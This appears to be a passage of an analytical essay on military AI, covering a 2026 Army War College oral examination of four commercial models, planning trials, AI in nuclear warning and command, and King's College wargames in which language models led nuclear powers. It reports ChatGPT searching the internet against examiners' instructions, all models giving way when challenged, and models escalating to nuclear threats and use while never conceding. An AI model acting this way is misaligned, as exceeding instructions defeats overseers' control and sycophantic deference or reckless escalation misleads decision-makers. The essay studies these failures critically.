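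Representational fit is how well the system detects relevant facts and presents them clearly, without overloading the staff or exposing it to the enemy. In the valley, officers need to see the odd spacing, the age of each sighting and how sure the model is. A system that sends out so many signals that the enemy can locate the headquarters fits badly, however sharp its pictures. To measure how well a model spots anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, a standard measure that counts both false alarms and misses:

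F1 = 2 × correct alarms ÷ (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + missed anomalies)

Suppose the model raised 40 correct alarms and 20 false ones in a month, and missed 10 real anomalies. Its score would be 80 ÷ 110, or about 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

Inferential fit is how well people and machines together turn those facts into explanations that are plausible, consistent with what they already know and useful for action. Reasoning from a surprising fact to its best explanation is called abduction. The vehicles might be a feint, or they might be protecting air defences or long-range guns. Radar signals would favour air defences, while a lack of supply trucks would count against an imminent attack. The staff should also consider ordinary explanations, such as soft ground. How sure the commander needs to be depends on the action. A weak hypothesis may justify sending a drone to look, but not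 a strike that reveals the position of the commander's own guns.

Adaptive fit is how well the system supports timely decisions and then learns from their results. Suppose the drone finds no air defences, and the crews had spread out only to avoid detection. The system should give less weight to air defences as an explanation when it next sees such a pattern, and the staff should ask whether they are watching for the right things. If the enemy notices this change and begins to hide launchers among scattered vehicles, the system will be more likely to miss them. Pfaff therefore wants staffs to repeat all the measurements in every cycle and track how the results change.

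This is a good checklist for designers, but a commander could not yet use it to decide when to trust a machine. Pfaff gives no minimum scores and reports no trial of the measures. He admits that a decision cannot be fully assessed until it has been carried out, which is much the same problem he finds with reliability. Learning from results also requires a second chance, which a commander would not have after a mistaken nuclear launch.

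Another problem is "cognitive resonance", a measure Pfaff adopts from two other researchers. It scores from 0 to 1 how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. A program could score close to 1 by agreeing with its commander, and would score badly if it proposed another Vicksburg. Pfaff also wants officers to challenge the machine's recommendations, and a measure that rewards agreement works against this.

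Pfaff's case for human judgement is stronger on responsibility. If the Army blames commanders for everything they should have known, they may avoid systems they cannot fully understand. If it blames them only for what they could have known, they can use an opaque machine as an excuse. Pfaff does not resolve this dilemma, but he wants designers to mark in advance the points at which a person must decide.

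### The oral examination

In February and March 2026 the War College gave four commercial AI systems the oral examination that its own students take after their core courses. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that all four passed. Eight faculty members, in three panels, questioned each system aloud. They chose two or three questions from the official list of twelve and asked whatever follow-up questions they liked, in sessions of 15 minutes to an hour. The systems received no course materials.

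The panels used the students' rubric, which gives equal weight to strategic thinking, communication and integrating ideas from different courses. A student needs at least a B in each. The table converts the letter grades to the college's scale, on which an A is 4.00 and a B is 3.00.

| System | Mean grade | Standard deviation | Range | Number of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 (A) | 0.32 | 3.33–4.33 | 16 |
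| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 (B+) | 0.27 | 2.67–3.67 | 15 |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 (B+) | 0.29 | 3.00–3.67 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 (B+) | 0.26 | 3.00–3.67 | 13 |

Claude averaged 4.00 for integration, 4.00 for strategic thinking and 3.94 for communication. Boyce and colleagues tested the differences between systems with an analysis of variance, which compares the gaps between systems with the spread of grades within each one. If the four systems were equally good, gaps this large would appear by chance less than once in a thousand trials (F(3, 54) = 17.90, p < 0.001). The choice of system accounted for about half of the variation in grades (η² = 0.499). Claude differed significantly from each of the other three systems, which did not differ significantly from one another.

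The ranking is more reliable than the reported probability. Claude came first with every panel, but the statistical test assumes independent scores, and each examiner gave several grades for the same conversation. The analysis also counts 58 scores, while the table has 57. All the examiners knew they were questioning AI. One of them was John Nagl, a co-author of the article, and Claude named him among the main thinkers behind US counterinsurgency in Iraq, apparently without knowing he was there. "Passed" is also slightly generous, because ChatGPT's lowest score was a B-minus, which would fail a student in that category. The article bases the pass on ChatGPT's combined grades.

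The follow-up questions were more informative than the grades. ChatGPT's first answers lasted about 30 seconds even after the examiners had asked for five minutes, and it searched the internet although they had forbidden outside sources. Gemini's answers were much weaker by the second question and repetitive by the third, and after 10 to 15 minutes its voice grew deeper and garbled. Grok began with full answers but by the twentieth minute was speaking in clipped bullet points. Claude could talk for nine or ten minutes until someone stopped it. Some of this decline may come from the voice software rather than the models' reasoning, and a written examination would help separate the two.

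All four models also tended to give way when challenged. When told of a planning error, Claude immediately agreed. Students sometimes do the same, but a staff officer who drops a sound objection as soon as the general disapproves is of little use. The results apply only to the versions tested, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models.

### What the planning trials found

Trials closer to a headquarters' daily work gave less favorable results. In a December 2025 *Parameters* article, Blair Wilcox and Pfaff examined Donovan, a planning program made by Scale AI. Pfaff recounts that Donovan could not calculate distances or movement over terrain, so its answers to questions that required those calculations were guesses.

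A language model that has only learned what plans usually look like may misjudge how long a convoy needs. If 120 vehicles travel 100 metres apart at 30 kilometres an hour, the column is about 12 kilometres long. The first vehicle takes three hours to cover 90 kilometres, and the last arrives 24 minutes later. The model may allow only three hours, leaving the rear of the column exposed when the artillery cover ends.

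Wilcox and Chase Metcalf found similar faults in a war game with Army staff officers responsible for North America. They reported in Military Strategy Magazine that language models could not calculate reliably or truly reason about geography, and lacked dependable long-term memory. They doubted that such models alone could run a staff process in which machines make their own decisions. Boyce and colleagues describe another failure in the college's war games, in which a system did not prompt planners to consider Taiwan, which was critical to the problem, because it was missing from the scenario data.

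Engineers can connect a language model to a mapping program and a calculator, so poor arithmetic is a weak reason to keep AI out of planning permanently. Overlooking Taiwan is closer to a failure of judgement, since the planner's task was to notice what the scenario left out. But it is a single case, and human staffs miss things too. The findings also don't come from wholly separate teams, because Wilcox worked on both trials and Metcalf was also an examiner in the oral test.

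### What would show judgement?

The disagreement depends on whether passing an examination or planning faster shows judgement under uncertainty. Boyce and colleagues say the examination measures a grasp of strategic ideas but does not test decisions with serious consequences. They still conclude that machines lack the wisdom of experienced officers, which the examination did not measure either. If Claude's pass does not prove judgement, neither does a colonel's, which supports Hill and Gerras's argument.

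Speed is no better as evidence. According to a 2024 Georgetown University study that Pfaff cites, AI allowed 20 people to direct artillery and air support for the XVIII Airborne Corps, work that took far more people in the Iraq War. That is a large reduction in labour, but it does not show that the staff chose better targets. Breaking Defense reported in September 2025 that Air Force software wrote battle plans faster than people could, but that some of the plans were wrong.

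A better test would be a war game against human opponents who adapt, with important facts hidden and some false reports planted. Officers alone, AI alone and officers using AI would all face the same situations. Each team would record its decision and its confidence before learning the result, and referees would grade the decisions without knowing who had made them. About 70 per cent of the decisions that a team gave a 70 per cent chance of success should succeed. The referees should also challenge sound and unsound decisions equally often, to distinguish good judges, who abandon only the unsound ones, from systems that give way to every challenge.

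Repeating the game many times would partly answer Pfaff's objection about reliability. No one can verify a single forecast of enemy intent in advance, but a planner who does well in 200 varied games deserves more trust than one who does well in 20. The games may still not resemble war. Sparrow and Henschke think machines would already direct operations better than people if war were only a matter of moving units on a screen, but that poor simulation of weapons, terrain and populations holds them back. A program could also learn to exploit the game's mistakes.

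Commanders therefore have better grounds for delegating missile defence to machines than for delegating a campaign, because they can test missile defence against real missiles on a range. Any test of how well a machine runs a campaign should also be given to officers. Until officers have taken it, commanders can only assume that human judgement is better, just as they can only assume that the machine's is.

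## Deterrence, crisis escalation and nuclear command

AI could strengthen deterrence by giving governments better warning of an attack, making an invasion less likely to succeed and helping nuclear forces survive a first strike. It could also weaken deterrence, because faster weapons leave leaders less time to decide, software can mistake an exercise for an attack, and a rival that can find hidden missiles can threaten to destroy them. War College authors have written far more about AI in headquarters than about its effect on deterrence, so most of the evidence in this section comes from outside the college.

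### What the Annual Estimates ask

The US Army War College's *Academic Year 2025–26 Annual Estimate of the Strategic Security Environment* (2025) has 15 sections and 100 research questions from 43 military organisations. Its catalogue entry lists artificial intelligence, machine learning and nuclear deterrence among the keywords, which shows that all three subjects come up in the document but not that it connects them.

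The US Army War College's 2026–27 list of research questions largely treats AI and nuclear weapons separately. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, sponsors two of the questions. One is about how the Army should fight, and keep fighting, if an enemy uses a small number of nuclear weapons in a regional war. The other is about balancing deterrence against risks to global stability, including how hypersonic missiles and Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence, affect what rivals believe about first and second strikes. It also covers nuclear psychology and command structures. AI would fit easily into the second question, but neither question mentions it.

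Other commands do link AI to deterrence, but without mentioning nuclear weapons. The Army's Transformation and Training Command wants to know how AI, robot swarms, hypersonic weapons and directed energy will affect the Army's ability to deter China in 2045. Special Operations Command wants research on deterring China to cover AI and uncrewed systems. Cyber Command worries that the rush to adopt AI will create new vulnerabilities, as building cyberspace did. Space Command asks about using AI to protect satellites from cyberattack. That question comes closest to nuclear command and control, because the United States relies on satellites for early warning of missiles.

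The introduction to the 2026–27 volume predicts that the damage to Iran's air defences, missiles and nuclear programme will discourage future provocation, but says the resulting deterrent is hard to assess. It also suggests research on better crisis communications between Washington and Beijing.

A non-exhaustive search of the US Army War College Press's catalogue found no study devoted to AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Press's *Content Posted in 2025* (2025) lists Spenser Warren's work on Russia's novel nuclear weapons, which is a different subject.

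### Would stronger denial deter?

AI's most obvious contribution is to deterrence by denial. Cheap drones of the kind Davis describes could sink many of the ships in an invasion fleet, and AI could help them find their targets after jamming has cut off their pilots. Two recent *Parameters* articles, neither of them about AI, give reasons to doubt that this would make China less likely to invade Taiwan.

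According to Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, strategists use "denial" in two senses. The first, convincing an adversary that it cannot get what it wants, comes from the theory of coercion that civilian scholars developed after the invention of nuclear weapons. The second, limiting what an adversary can do, whatever it believes, comes from naval theorists such as Alfred Thayer Mahan and Julian Corbett, who wrote about control of the sea. Analysts of the South China Sea often mix the two. Zilincik notes that Luis Simón counts a blockade as deterrence by denial, while Derek Grossman and John Speed Meyers treat a distant blockade as an alternative to denial.

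The distinction matters for AI because coercion usually requires a government to show what it can do, while denying control often works through surprise. A swarm of drones that can recognise landing ships would restrict China's movements even if Beijing did not know about it, but it could deter an invasion only if Beijing knew about it and believed it would work. The quality of software is hard to display, and a realistic demonstration would help Chinese engineers find a counter. The United States might therefore have to choose between keeping an AI weapon effective and using it to deter.

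Restricting an enemy's movements may not frustrate its aims. Zilincik cites Sun Tzu, who advised generals to place their own soldiers where they could not retreat, so that they would fight harder. Surrounding such an army would therefore help its general. In the 2026–27 list, US Indo-Pacific Command asks whether deterrence by denial applies to Oceania and Diego Garcia as it does to the First Island Chain, the line of islands that includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines.

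Lucas Ziller argues in Parameters' *Winter 2025–26* issue (2025) that denial alone will not deter China from trying to take Taiwan by force, because a denial strategy neglects the ideology and psychology of the Chinese Communist Party. He proposes combining denial with punishment, using civilian and military means coordinated by a joint interagency organisation.

An invented example shows how he could be right even if AI makes denial much stronger. Suppose that Beijing values unification at 100, puts the losses from an invasion at 40, and gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. Attacking is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10, which is better than doing nothing if doing nothing is worth 0. If AI-guided weapons cut the chance of success to 30 per cent, attacking is worth −10 and denial has worked. But if China's leaders think that doing nothing would mean losing Taiwan for good, and they value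 that at −20, they will still prefer to attack. Threatening punishment that they expect to add 15 to their losses would lower the value of attacking to −25 and deter them.

Real leaders do not assign numbers like these, and outsiders could not see them if they did. But the example shows that advocates of AI-enabled denial would have to establish that an invasion would probably fail, that Beijing believes this, and that Beijing considers a failed invasion worse than waiting.

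### Better warning and less time

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. Software that compares satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted signals might detect a launch earlier or give leaders more confidence that nothing has happened. In 1983 the Soviet warning system that Stanislav Petrov was monitoring mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles. A well-trained program might have told the two apart.

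Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He strongly favoured military AI, but in 2019 he said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he hesitated. In a 2025 article for *Arms Control Today*, he treated nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as a collection of systems that carry different risks, so the useful question is which of them AI might enter.

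US doctrine lists five functions of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, managing forces and directing them. Managing forces includes maintenance, and if a program wrongly predicts when a part will fail, people usually have time to notice. A fault in monitoring could send the president a false warning within minutes. Planning software might omit the least violent option from the president's list, even though the president would formally remain in charge. AI is most dangerous in directing forces, where an error could transmit an order nobody gave or block a real one.

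Warning looks like a promising use, but even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Take an illustration in which there is a 0.1 per cent chance of an attack on a given day. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the days without one. The chance that an alarm is real is:

(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

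Over 100,000 such days there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99. It would also raise 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 days. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9 per cent, would be real. If AI halved the number of false alarms, which would be a large technical improvement, the share of real alarms would rise only to about 17 per cent.

These figures probably overstate the share of the machine's alarms that would be real. A daily risk of 0.1 per cent is about 30 per cent a year, much higher than the peacetime risk is likely to be. If the daily risk were one in a million, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real.

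Adding a second, independent sensor helps far more than modestly improving the first. If an equally good second sensor also raises the alarm, the chance of a real attack rises from 9 per cent to about 91 per cent. The United States already checks satellite warnings against ground radar for this reason. AI could undermine this check if one program interprets both sets of data, because the same error could then produce both alarms. If the two sensors always made the same mistakes, the chance of a real attack would stay at 9 per cent even when both raised the alarm.

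The chance that an alarm is real also changes in a crisis. If officers have good reason to put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent before any alarm, a single alarm is real about 84 per cent of the time. The change comes mostly from their judgement of the enemy's intentions, which no sensor can measure. If that judgement is wrong, a very accurate warning system will make them more confident in it.

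AI's effect on decision time is similarly uncertain. It could give a president several extra minutes by analysing data faster. But those minutes are lost if AI also speeds up the attack, or if the president's advisers expect a decision as soon as the machine produces an answer. Governments gain time from AI only if they decide in advance to use the extra minutes for checking.

### Can nuclear forces still hide?

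Nuclear deterrence depends on the forces that would survive a first strike. AI could protect these forces by varying the routes of mobile launchers, predicting when satellites will pass overhead and rerouting orders after an attack has destroyed part of the network. It could also help an attacker search satellite images for launchers or pick out the sound of a submarine from ocean noise.

Destroying all of a country's mobile launchers is difficult even when an attack on any one of them is likely to succeed. Suppose a country has 20 launchers and its rival has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the rival has only a 12 per cent chance of destroying all 20, and on average two survive to retaliate. Even with a 99 per cent chance against each launcher, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one survives, which would give a government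 that fears losing a single city reason to hold back.

A country whose submarines are being hunted does not know how good its rival's software is, and may assume the worst. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz with Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, argues that countries are more likely to adopt risky forms of automation when they fear for their second-strike forces. A country might authorize a machine to retaliate if its leaders are killed, or prepare to launch on warning. AI could therefore make nuclear forces less safe even if it never finds a submarine. The article also argues that automation, used well, could reduce accidents and give leaders more time.

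Automation may also tempt governments as a way to strengthen deterrence. In 2025, Horowitz and Schwartz reported survey experiments in which nuclear threats seemed more credible when an automated system would carry them out. The reasoning is that a leader who cannot call off the retaliation cannot be talked out of it. But that leader also could not stop a response to a false alarm, so automation could make crises much less stable even if it strengthens deterrence in theory.

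The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is less worried about the balance of AI capabilities itself. Its *Algorithmic Stability* concludes that this balance is unlikely to affect the perceived risk of escalation, but that states will increasingly target one another's battle networks, the sensors and links that direct their forces. A state that attacks an enemy's algorithms must take care not to blind the enemy altogether. If the same network also carries warnings of nuclear attack, blinding the enemy could lead to inadvertent escalation.

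Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, cautions against hype. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), she and Shawn Lonergan found that cyber operations had rarely led to escalation, despite many predictions that they would. That is a good reason to distrust claims that AI must make nuclear war more likely. It is weaker evidence about nuclear warning, because a government can spend weeks investigating a hacked ministry before responding, but may feel it has only minutes to respond to an apparent missile launch.

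### The King's College simulations

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had language models act as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once.

In each turn, the models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but each option also had a number, which Payne used to define four nuclear thresholds. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached them.

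| Threshold | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical use in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached a strategic threat. Payne defines tactical use as the actual use of tactical nuclear weapons, but any action that scores 450 or more crosses the threshold. That includes a threat of strategic attack, which scores 850 and which Claude described as stopping short of nuclear use. A game in which a model jumped straight to such a threat would therefore count as one with tactical use, so the 95 per cent may be too high. King's College London made a different claim in its press release, *Artificial intelligence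 under nuclear pressure*, reporting that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios.

Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases resulted from a rule that simulated accidents. Under this rule, nuclear actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more extreme than the player intended, and the opponent never learned it was an accident. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war. Both choices were already extreme, but counting strategic wars alone would make GPT-5.2 look more willing than Gemini to start one.

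Deadlines changed the models' behaviour sharply. In games without one, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 per cent of its games, while Claude's win rate fell from 100 to 33 per cent. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not completely separate their effect from that of the story. Still, the change is large enough to suggest that testing a model in one kind of crisis is a poor way to predict its behaviour in another.

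Nuclear threats rarely worked in these games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions whose aftermath Payne could observe. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. In the War College's oral examination, by contrast, the models readily gave way to their examiners. In a crisis, the same kind of system may defer too much to the officer it advises and concede too little to the enemy.

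### Did the models or the game cause the escalation?

The scoring may be part of the explanation. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side won outright when its advantage reached five points. Players who wanted to win therefore had a reason to escalate further than their opponents, and the score did not account for the harm to people from a nuclear strike.

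League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe games that support the same conclusion. The analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear states with a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so League and Dawson cannot say which difference between their games and Payne's mattered.

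Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for an explanation in the models' training instead. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Private doubts seldom appear in the texts models learn from. Panda and Reddie also object to treating games between language models as evidence about human crises. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement, and think that games played by language models mainly provide information about the models themselves.

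Neither scoring nor training alone can explain Payne's results. All three models played under the same scoring rules, yet GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games while Claude escalated, so the models must differ. But GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when it faced a deadline, even though its training had not changed. League and Dawson propose to separate the causes by running one fixed model a few hundred times in a single scenario, varying whether it is given a goal or chooses its own, and whether it picks moves from a menu or moves freely. Repetition alone would not be enough, because a biased model will keep giving the same biased answer.

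Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and developers have since released newer models. His study also had no human players for comparison. He cites earlier research by Lamparth and colleagues, who found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, but that study used a different game and different models.

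These limits matter less for the narrower question of whether a commander should take a model's advice at face value in a crisis. Militaries already use such systems to support decisions, though Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." If a deadline or a stated goal can change the advice so much, the wording of an officer's request could affect which options reach a president.

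### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account of the meeting. The statement was not a treaty and contained no means of verification. It set no limits on AI in warning systems or in the advice leaders receive.

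Xi and President Donald Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI ...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but Voice of America reported that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Involvement is also weaker than control, since human approval can be a formality. Either commitment would still allow a president to order a nuclear strike in response to a false alarm from an AI system.
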